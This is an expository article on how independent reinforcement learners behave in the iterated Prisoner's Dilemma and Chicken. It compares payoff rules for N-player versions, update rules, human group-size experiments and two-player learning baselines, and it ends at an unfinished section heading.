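# Independent learners in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken: how cooperation changes with the number of players

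## Independent learners, repeated games and social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which individual incentives lead to a poor collective result that cooperation would avoid. In two standard examples, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and earns most by defecting while the other cooperates. Game theorists study what rational players would do in such games, and computer scientists also study what learning programs end up doing. These programs use reinforcement learning, a class of methods for sequential decision making (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward over time. An independent learner, also called a naive learner, uses only its own reward and treats the other players as part of its environment.

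### Two games and four payoffs

A game with two players and two actions has four payoffs, conventionally written R, P, T and S. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives these payoffs for the two games, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

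| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example that fits the first table exactly. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, both have 3, and if both keep their caps, both have 1. If only one gives a cap away, the giver has 0 and the other has 4. Each does better by keeping their cap whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than both keep their caps.

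Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Swerving is cooperation and driving on is defection. The game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the order of the two lowest payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma T > R > P > S, so a player does worst by cooperating alone. In Chicken T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player, and a driver who knows that the other will not swerve does better to swerve.

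Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The condition on 2R makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. Players have both motives in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only greed in Chicken.

The two games differ in how much payoff a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting, with the others' actions held fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the loss is 1 whatever the other player does. In Chicken, a player who cooperates loses 1 against a cooperator but gains 1 against a defector.

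A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. If the players meet only once, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one player cooperates and the other defects. In the third, with these payoffs, each player cooperates with probability one half and earns 2 on average, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. All three produce a cooperation rate (the share of all actions that are cooperative) of 50%. A 50% rate in Chicken is therefore no evidence that the players have learned to cooperate more than they would in a one-shot equilibrium, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would be far above the one-shot equilibrium rate of zero.

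### Why repetition matters

In a single round no player can answer what the other has done. Repetition makes an answer possible, and how much the answer matters depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: a reward t rounds ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value, and a player tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

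One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues after each round, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this hardly changes the mathematics. At γ = 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a game would then last 100 rounds on average.

Under grim trigger, the harshest form of conditional cooperation, a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma follow it, each earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/3. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, derives the general threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), and a second one for tit for tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The most tempting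 deviation against tit for tat can be to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and ruling that out requires γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). With the payoffs above, this is again 1/3. With the other common payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the thresholds are 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit for tat, whose punishment is milder.

Repeated Chicken can also support mutual cooperation, but with a different threat. If one player defects alone, the other can defect from then on, and the first player's best reply is to cooperate and take 1 per round. The first player then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so with these payoffs the threshold is again 1/3.

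All of this assumes that the players do not know which round is the last. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma know that the game will last exactly n rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in round n, hence none in round n − 1, and so on back to the first round. Experiments with learners usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, but a learner that does not observe the round number cannot treat the last round differently from the others.

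An independent learner must observe something about the past. The simplest way to do this is with a memory-one strategy, which chooses the next action using only the previous round's actions. For two such agents in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means paying a cost to give the other a larger benefit, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds three deterministic strategies that can be best responses to themselves when random moves are rare. They are permanent defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In the one-shot game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

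Permanent defection is still an equilibrium. The folk theorem establishes that sufficiently patient players have many equilibria, covering nearly every division of payoffs that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold them to. Knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium is therefore little help in predicting whether learners will reach it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm.

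### What makes a learner independent

The term "independent learner" comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), which distinguishes two ways of applying reinforcement learning to several agents. An independent learner estimates the value of each of its own actions from the rewards that followed them. A joint-action learner estimates the value of every combination of its own and the other agents' actions, and tracks how often the others choose each action. With two players and two actions each, an independent learner stores two values, while a joint-action learner stores four, plus its estimates of how often the other player chooses each action.

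Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners in a game where both agents received 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. The joint-action learners did only slightly better. Before acting, they averaged their values for the four joint actions over what they expected the partner to do, and these averages were close to the values that independent learners learned directly. The game had no conflict of interest, so it is weak evidence about social dilemmas, but it suggests that seeing what others do adds little unless the agent can use the information.

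An independent learner may also see the others' past actions. A memory-one learner, for example, sees the last round's actions but is still independent, because it treats them as part of the situation it responds to. It does not model the other players as learners. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, in which agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning".

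The drawback of this simplicity is non-stationarity. Single-agent methods assume a Markov decision process, an environment in which the same action in the same situation always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next situations. An independent learner's environment meets this assumption if the other players' policies stay fixed, but not once they learn too. Claus and Boutilier point out that the usual guarantee of convergence then no longer holds. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the other common name for this difficulty, the moving target problem.

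A partner that is also learning affects the two dilemmas differently. Suppose a learner without memory plays Chicken against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating earns the learner 2.8 per round on average and defecting earns 3.6, so it learns to defect. If the partner's cooperation then falls to 20% as it learns too, cooperating earns 1.4 and defecting 0.8, so defecting is no longer the best action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same shift lowers the average payoff for cooperating from 2.7 to 0.6 and for defecting from 3.7 to 1.6, so defecting stays ahead by exactly 1. The best action there can change only when players have memory. For a patient player, cooperation is the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner, while defection is the best reply to a partner who always defects, and a partner may change from one strategy to the other during training.

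Researchers still use independent learners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method "useful but dangerous" and notes that it is simple, scales easily and reuses single-agent code. Each learner's environment changes as the others learn, and this is also part of what researchers study when they want to understand self-interested learners rather than design better ones.

### Three update rules

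**Q-learning** keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In a repeated game the state s is whatever the learner remembers, for instance both players' last actions. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate; with a small α, as Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, put it, the player retains more of its past experience. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

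**SARSA** differs in one term. Where Q-learning takes the best available next action, SARSA takes the action a′ that the learner actually chooses next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose both players have just cooperated for a reward of 3, γ is 0.9, and the learner values cooperating next at 20 and defecting next at 14. If it defects next as random exploration, Q-learning moves its estimate of the value of the earlier cooperation towards 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and SARSA moves it towards 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6. SARSA's estimate therefore includes the reward lost through the learner's own exploration. *On-Policy Learning* gives this as the reason to prefer SARSA where mistakes lead to large losses. An exploratory defection can lead to such losses if the partner retaliates.

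**Policy gradient** methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and θ stands for the parameters that determine it, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a|s).

Here A, the advantage, is the amount by which the discounted reward exceeded what the learner expected in that state, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes a more probable. Actions that turned out better than expected become more frequent. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used refinement that guards against overly large steps. It computes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

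min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and c is a small number such as 0.2. Once a successful action has become 20% more probable, pushing it further in the same update brings no gain.

### Exploration, episodes and training runs

A learner that always took the action it currently rated best might never discover a better one, so every method includes some exploration. Q-learning and SARSA commonly use ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Boltzmann exploration makes higher-valued actions more probable without excluding the rest, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them. Policy gradient methods need no separate exploration mechanism as long as the policy itself stays random.

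With two actions and ε = 0.1, exploration makes a learner that has settled on defection cooperate 5% of the time. Exploration has a larger effect on a cooperating group, and the effect depends on the group's size. If every member prefers to cooperate, at least one player defects by accident in about 10% of rounds with two players and about 40% with ten. A strategy like grim trigger, which defects permanently after any defection, therefore encounters defections much more often in the larger group, even though each player's error rate is the same.

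An episode is one stretch of play from a fresh start to a stopping point. A training run trains a group from one random initialisation, usually over many episodes. Runs are often called "seeds", after the starting value that fixes their random numbers. The distinction matters because rounds within a run are not independent trials. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, the independent learners settled on one solution in about half of the 100 trials and on the other in the rest, and the smooth average curve did not resemble the individual trials. Similarly, an average cooperation rate of 50% in a dilemma could come from every run ending half cooperative, or from half the runs ending in full cooperation and half in full defection.

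### The question for larger groups

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that two independent learners often end in mutual defection. Cooperation may fall further as more players join, but any fall could come from the game, the learners or the measurement. Each payoff table can be extended to more players in several ways, some of which change how much a player gives up by cooperating. The learning problem also changes, since each learner in a ten-player game must adapt to nine changing players instead of one and has more accidental defections to interpret. The choice of measure can also distort the comparison. The sum of all payoffs, for example, grows with the number of players even when nobody behaves differently, so comparing totals across group sizes can hide a fall in cooperation or suggest a gain that no individual player has received.

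## Writing the payoffs for more than two players

A symmetric game with two players and two actions has four payoffs. With N players it has 2N, because the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting can each vary with how many of the other N − 1 players cooperate. A ten-player game therefore has 20. An N-player Prisoner's Dilemma has to meet only two conditions: each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Very different games meet both conditions, and the four studies of learners discussed below each use a different one.

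Two quantities make the rules comparable: the private cost of cooperating instead of defecting, with the others' actions held fixed, and the gain, which is what each player gets when all cooperate minus what each gets when all defect. The private cost divided by the gain, z for short, has a direct meaning in repeated play. If everyone follows grim trigger, a player who defects saves the private cost once and loses the gain in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

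γ ≥ z/(1 + z),

with z measured while all the others cooperate. A ratio of 1/3 requires a discount factor γ of at least 1/4, and a ratio of 1 requires at least 1/2.

### Four rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the formulas below, m is the number of other players who cooperate.

**The additive rule** comes from Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, who trained groups of three to five. Each cooperating co-player adds 2 points to a player's payoff, and defecting adds 1:

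cooperate: 2m  defect: 2m + 1

A player always gives up 1 by cooperating. Each player gets 2(N − 1) if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, so each gains 2N − 3 from mutual cooperation. The ratio of the amount given up to the gain is 1/(2N − 3), which is 1/3 with three players and 1/7 with five. The ratio falls as the group grows because each cooperator benefits more people while giving up the same amount.

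**The shared-pot rule** is the public goods game, which Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, used with a contribution of 1. Cooperators pay into a pot, the pot grows by a factor f, and all N players split it equally, including those who paid nothing:

cooperate: f(m + 1)/N − 1  defect: fm/N

A cooperator gets f/N of the contribution back, so the private cost here is 1 − f/N, and the gain is f − 1. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that the game is a dilemma only if f lies between 1 and N, because below 1 contributing benefits nobody overall, and above N each player does better by contributing. Barbosa and colleagues kept f at 2 when they varied the number of players, which makes the ratio of cost to gain 1 − 2/N. The ratio is 0.33 with three players and 0.6 with five, and it approaches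 1 in very large groups. With two players it is zero, so this series has no two-player dilemma.

With three players, the additive rule and the shared pot with f = 2 are the same game, because multiplying the shared-pot payoffs by 3 and adding 1 gives the additive payoffs. As more players are added, the two series move in opposite directions.

**The interpolation rule** keeps the four two-player payoffs and uses the share of co-players who cooperate to move between them. Tcaci and Huyck, in *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, used it with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

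cooperate: S + (R − S)m/(N − 1)  defect: P + (T − P)m/(N − 1)

This is the average payoff from playing the same action against every co-player in separate two-player games. The private cost is 1 when nobody else cooperates and 2 when everybody else does, while the gain is always 2. The ratio therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 as more of the others cooperate, whatever the value of N. The first cooperator adds 3 points to the group's total and the last adds 1, so the overall reward does not rise quite linearly with the number of cooperators, although Tcaci and Huyck describe it as linear. It would be linear with T = 4, where the private cost is always 1 and the ratio always 0.5.

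**The selfish-weight rule** is from Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*. Each player divides M units between a selfish goal and a group goal, and k is the weight of the selfish goal relative to the group's. With M = 1 a player has just two actions, and after rescaling the payoffs are

cooperate: [(m + 1)/N − k]/(1 − k)  defect: (m/N)/(1 − k)

Everyone gets 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, and the average payoff equals the cooperation rate. The gain is therefore 1, so the ratio of private cost to gain equals the private cost, (k − 1/N)/(1 − k). The game is a dilemma for any k between 1/N and 1. Stimpson and Goodrich drew k uniformly from this range, which widens as N grows, when they compared Q-learners in groups of two, three and ten. Writing k as 1/N + u(1 − 1/N), with u uniform between 0 and 1, turns the ratio into u/(1 − u). This doesn't depend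 on N, so the ratio has the same distribution at every group size. Its median is 1, a quarter of the games have a ratio below 1/3, and another quarter have one above 3. The discount factor that grim trigger requires is u. At their γ of 0.9, mutual cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium in nine games out of ten, for players with enough memory to follow the strategy.

Drawing k matters because, with k fixed at 0.6, the ratio would rise from 0.25 for two players to 0.67 for three and 1.25 for ten. A fixed k is equivalent to a shared pot with f = 1/k.

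### What each rule can show

| Rule | Private cost | Gain per player | Cost ÷ gain | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 2N − 3 | 1/(2N − 3) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Shared pot, f = 2 | 1 − 2/N | 1 | 1 − 2/N | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Interpolation, T = 5 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Selfish weight, k drawn uniformly | (k − 1/N)/(1 − k) | 1 | (k − 1/N)/(1 − k) | median 1 | median 1 | median 1 |

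Under the additive rule, the bargain improves as N grows, so if cooperation falls, the cause must be something else about larger groups, such as the difficulty of learning among more learners. If cooperation holds steady or rises, the result is ambiguous, because the better bargain may have offset a real difficulty.

The shared pot with a fixed f has the opposite weakness, because the incentives alone would lead us to expect cooperation to fall as the group grows. Cooperation that survives in large groups is therefore impressive, but a fall is hard to interpret. Barbosa and colleagues attribute the fall they found to the difficulty of coordinating a larger group. They may be right, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of the rise in the ratio.

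The interpolation rule removes this confound but leaves another, because one player's defection does less harm to each co-player as the group grows. When one player stops cooperating, each cooperating co-player loses 3/(N − 1) points, which is 3 points with two players and a third of a point with ten. In larger groups, a defection is therefore harder to notice and one player's retaliation is weaker. Under the additive rule, every co-player loses 2 points regardless of group size.

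With linear payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises each co-player's by h. Each player therefore gains (N − 1)h − c when everyone cooperates rather than defects. If c stays fixed as N grows, a designer can hold either h or this gain constant, but not both.

The selfish-weight rule makes averages comparable across group sizes, but each average mixes games where cooperation is easy with games where it is very unlikely. An average payoff of 0.2 could mean that learners cooperate fully in the easiest fifth of games or a little in all of them. Reporting the results by ratio would separate these cases. It would also help to distinguish variation between training runs caused by the random initialisation from variation caused by the game.

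The rules also differ in how easily learners can discover that defecting earns more. Early in training, co-players act more or less at random, which adds noise to every reward. If each cooperates half the time, the standard deviation of this noise under the additive rule is √(N − 1), or 1.4 points with three players and 3 with ten, while the advantage of defecting stays at 1. A learner therefore needs about four and a half times as many rounds in the larger group to estimate that advantage with the same precision. In the shared pot with f = 2, going from three to ten players reduces the noise from 0.47 to 0.30 and raises the advantage of defecting from 0.33 to 0.8, so larger groups can learn to defect sooner. If training stops after the same number of rounds at every N, researchers could mistake slow learning for cooperation under the additive rule.

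### Three ways to extend Chicken

In N-player Chicken, a player prefers to defect if someone else cooperates but prefers to cooperate if nobody else will. The usual example is the Snowdrift game, in which drivers stuck behind a snowdrift can shovel or wait. If at least one shovels, everyone gets the benefit b of a clear road, and the shovellers split a fixed cost c, which is smaller than b. With i shovellers, each of them gets b − c/i, as in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024), and the other drivers get b. If nobody shovels, everyone gets 0.

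The volunteer's dilemma differs from Snowdrift only in that every volunteer bears the full cost c, however many there are. A second volunteer therefore bears the cost without helping anyone, whereas a second shoveller in Snowdrift reduces the first one's work.

A third design keeps the two-player game and has members of a population meet in random pairs. The two-player Snowdrift payoffs are T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0. *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013), an experiment with human players, summarises them by the cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/(2b − c). This ratio is also the private cost of cooperating with a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. The equilibrium share of cooperators is 1 − r, and in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, simulated populations on a regular random network settled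 close to that share. Each payoff depends on only two actions, so the group size is two whatever the population size.

To compare the three designs, one can work out the symmetric equilibrium, in which every player cooperates with the same probability p and is indifferent between the two actions. In the volunteer's dilemma this happens when the cost equals the benefit times the chance that nobody else volunteers:

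c = b(1 − p)^(N − 1)

In Snowdrift, the left side is instead a shoveller's expected share of the cost, c[1 − (1 − p)^N]/(Np). The table gives the resulting cooperation rates for b = 4 and c = 2. For random pairs, N is the population size.

| Game | Cost ÷ gain when all others cooperate | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 1/(2N − 1) | 67% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 1 | 50% | 29% | 16% | 7% |
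| Snowdrift in random pairs | 1/3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In the first two games the cooperation rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the expected number of cooperators hardly changes. In Snowdrift that number stays near 1.3. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* and *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) both find this 1/N decline in large groups, using models of evolving populations. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) models players who compare their payoffs with an aspiration level and finds a similar trend, with larger groups needing a higher benefit to support cooperation.

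The cost-to-gain ratio predicts cooperation poorly in these games. In Snowdrift, the ratio falls as N grows, as it does under the additive rule, but equilibrium cooperation also falls. The ratio is calculated for a group in which everyone else shovels, whereas equilibrium cooperation depends mostly on the chance that no one else does.

A low cooperation rate also doesn't necessarily mean a bad result. Snowdrift and the volunteer's dilemma also have equilibria in which exactly one player cooperates, so the rate is 1/N and the road is always cleared. The total payoff in Snowdrift is Nb − c whether one player shovels or all do, and in the volunteer's dilemma a single volunteer is the best outcome for the group. The symmetric equilibrium is worse because sometimes nobody acts. With the payoffs above, the chance that nobody acts rises from 11% with two players to 22% with five in Snowdrift, and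 from 25% to 42% in the volunteer's dilemma. A 20% cooperation rate among five players could therefore mean that one player always shovels or that all five shovel only sometimes.

The interpolation rule can also be applied to Chicken payoffs, but it produces a different kind of game. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a player earns more by cooperating whenever fewer than half of the others cooperate. In a group of ten, a player therefore still prefers to cooperate when one other player does, which the definition of N-player Chicken rules out.

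Souly and colleagues trained learners in a Snowdrift game of the shared-cost kind, but they describe it only in words. Their appendix gives payoffs only for their other three games. The README of ucl-dark's *Pax*, a software library that their paper cites, mentions n-player matrix games and says users can set payoffs on the command line or in configuration files, but it gives no Snowdrift payoffs. Without b and c, we cannot calculate the symmetric equilibrium for their game, although the cooperation rate with a single shoveller is 1/N whatever their values.

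In Souly and colleagues' Tragedy of the Commons game, each cooperator loses 3, and everyone receives 5 if enough players cooperate. This would be a volunteer's dilemma if one cooperator were enough, but the game requires three in groups of both four and five. Players who choose at random are therefore more likely to reach the threshold in the larger group, doing so in 50% of rounds with five players and 31% with four. Because the threshold has to be a whole number, rounding alone can make the difficulty of reaching it rise and fall as players join.

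### Group size in one-shot games with people

Experiments with people show how much the payoff rule can matter. One old argument is that larger groups cooperate less because each member's benefit shrinks relative to the cost, but critics reply that the benefit need not shrink. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested both possibilities with participants recruited online, who each played once.

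In their public goods game, each person had 10 cents, and every cent contributed paid half a cent to each group member. Economists call this 0.5 the marginal per-capita return, which equals f/N, so holding it fixed means raising f in proportion to N. Average contributions were 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty, and the share of people who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gave up 10 cents to create 30 cents, split among the other players. Cooperation was 41% in pairs and 26% in groups of eleven (p = 0.04, with about 75 people in each condition).

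Both games have a cost-to-gain ratio of 0.5 in small groups. With forty players, the ratio falls to 0.03 in the public goods game but stays at 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a linear case of the interpolation rule. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when their size raises the benefit of cooperation or lowers its cost.

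Barcelo and Capraro explain the pattern with a model called cooperative equilibrium, in which people forecast how the game would go if everyone tried to act as one team. Each co-player might desert the team with some probability τ, so the chance that none does is (1 − τ)^(N − 1). In their formulas for the two games, τ equals z/(1 + z), the same expression as the discount factor required by grim trigger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma τ is 1/3 for any group size, so the chance that no co-player deserts falls from 67% in a pair to 2% in a group of eleven. In the public goods game τ drops from 1/3 to under 3%, so the chance that no co-player deserts rises despite the extra players. The model correctly predicts the direction of the change in both games, but not the amount of cooperation. It predicts that nobody will cooperate in the eleven-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a quarter did.

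Later experiments give weaker support. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) assigned 820 people to public goods games in groups of 4, 20 or 40, holding either f at 1.6 or the per-capita return at 0.4. People in groups of 4 contributed an average of 13.6 of their 20 tokens. With f fixed, the average fell to 11.0 in groups of 20, but in groups of 40 it was 12.7, not significantly different from groups of 4. With the per-capita return fixed, the averages were 14.1 in groups of 20 and 13.2 in groups of 40. Neither differed significantly from groups of 4, although the ratio fell from 1 in groups of 4 to 0.04 in groups of 40.

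A payoff rule can also change as the number of cooperators grows. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015), the benefit of cooperation levelled off as more people contributed, and medium-sized groups cooperated most. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) tried to locate this peak in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* by having the same people decide in groups of 5 to 40, with the benefit levelling off at 10 or 20 cooperators. They found no peak. Cooperation rose modestly with group size, and about half of the participants defected every time. However, everyone started in the group of 40 and worked down to the group of 5 over several months, so a gradual decline in willingness to cooperate would have produced the same pattern.

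Such results do not carry over directly to independent learners. Even in a single round, people's expectations and concern for others can make them respond to the gain. A learner without memory always earns more by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so even a large gain gives it no reason to cooperate. The gain can affect cooperation only when learners remember earlier rounds.

### Choosing a rule

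An experimenter should state what stays fixed as N grows, because "the same payoffs" is ambiguous. Even the public goods game has two common conventions. Barbosa and colleagues report f, while Zheng and colleagues write the payoff in terms of the per-capita return, f/N. Holding one constant as N grows changes the other. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language-model agents, varied the group size while holding the per-capita return at 0.4. Under the standard linear payoffs, this makes the cost-to-gain ratio 3 in groups of three, 1 in groups of four and 0.27 in groups of eight.

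If the question is whether larger groups of learners find cooperation harder for the same bargain, the ratio is the natural thing to hold fixed. In a public goods game this means choosing

f = N(1 + z)/(1 + zN).

For a ratio of 1/3, f is 2 with three players, 2.5 with five and about 3.1 with ten. If the experiment models a particular real situation, the payoffs should match it. A clean river benefits each resident as much when more people live beside it, so the per-capita return should stay fixed. If a cash prize is split among more winners, the total should stay fixed. In Chicken, the experimenter should also state whether cooperators share the cost and how many are needed, and should compare the learners' cooperation rate with the equilibrium rate for the same N. Where the choice is still arbitrary, it is useful to run both the additive rule and the shared pot with a fixed f, because the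 cost-to-gain ratio moves in opposite directions in the two as N grows. If cooperation falls with N in both, the change in the ratio cannot explain both declines.

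## The two-player result to compare against

Two independent learners usually end up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in Chicken one usually ends up yielding to the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma result has important exceptions. For example, one kind of learner provably can move from permanent defection to cooperation. The right baseline for judging the effect of extra players therefore depends on the payoffs and the learners' settings.

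### Learners without memory

The simplest learner has a single number to learn, its probability of cooperating. Call this x, and call the other player's probability y. The learner's average payoff per round is

xyR + x(1 − y)S + (1 − x)yT + (1 − x)(1 − y)P.

A gradient learner adjusts x in whichever direction raises this payoff, treating y as fixed. The slope with respect to x is

y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P).

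In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the slope is −1 for every value of y. Both players therefore cooperate less and less until they always defect, and each earns 1 per round. The starting point and the learning rate affect only how long this takes.

In Chicken with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, the slope is 1 − 2y, where y is the other player's probability of cooperating. A learner becomes more cooperative when y is below 0.5 and less cooperative when it is above. If both players cooperate half the time, neither moves. This is the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game, but it is unstable. If one player starts at 0.51 and the other at 0.49, their slopes are 0.02 and −0.02, so they move apart, which makes both slopes steeper. If each update moves a probability by 0.01 times its slope, the gap grows by 2% per update. After about 200 updates, the first player always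 cooperates and the second always defects.

The player who yields earns 1 per round and the other earns 4. Their total of 5 is less than the 6 they would earn from mutual cooperation but more than the 4 from the even mix. Fixed roles and the even mix give the same 50% cooperation rate. If each player yields in half of the training runs, each averages 2.5 per round across runs. With more players, the number who yield also matters.

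If the two players share one policy, x always equals y, so they can't reach the outcome that separate learners reach. Instead, the slope of 1 − 2x leads both to the even mix.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) found the same two patterns in simulations. Two naive learners always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in Chicken one learned to always defect and the other to always cooperate. Small differences in their initial parameters determined which one cooperated. The agents had no memory, but each could predict the other's action and respond to that prediction, so each could have learned to cooperate only with an opponent it expected to cooperate.

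Hutter also started two naive gradient learners close to such a policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating about 95% of the time when they predicted cooperation and about 5% when they predicted defection. Cooperation was high at first but began to decline after a few hundred updates. Against a partner who reciprocates, a player does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this never provokes retaliation. The learners therefore drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which gave each less reason to cooperate.

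### Adding one round of memory

Memory makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium for patient players, so it could change the result. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) was an early test. All its Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit for tat, but they had difficulty against another Q-learner, whose behaviour kept changing. The agents that did best had longer histories, used lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) reports that the agents without memory always learned to defect.

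The usual modern reference point comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The paper introduced LOLA, a method in which each learner anticipates the other's updates, and used two independent learners as the baseline. Each learner had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. The discount factor was 0.96.

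After 50 training runs, the independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, only 2% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. They followed the exact gradient of their expected payoff, so sampling noise cannot explain their failure to cooperate. Learners that estimated the gradient from sampled play had the same average. Foerster and colleagues then tried the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

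Adding 3 to every payoff in the matrix game gives T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. These are the payoffs the additive rule gives for two players, so the experiment is a baseline for the groups of three to five that Souly and colleagues trained. The ratio of private cost to gain is 1, and both grim trigger and tit for tat can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Mutual cooperation was therefore an equilibrium, but the learners did not reach it.

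A short calculation shows why. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and q after the player defects. Cooperating now costs 1 and adds 2γ(p − q) to the player's expected payoff in the next round. Leaving later rounds aside, cooperation pays only if

p − q > 1/(2γ),

which is 0.52 at γ = 0.96. An untrained partner that responds in much the same way to everything has a p − q close to zero. Each learner therefore finds that defecting pays and cooperates less in every situation, so neither develops the reciprocity that would make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

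### How Q-learners can cooperate without memory

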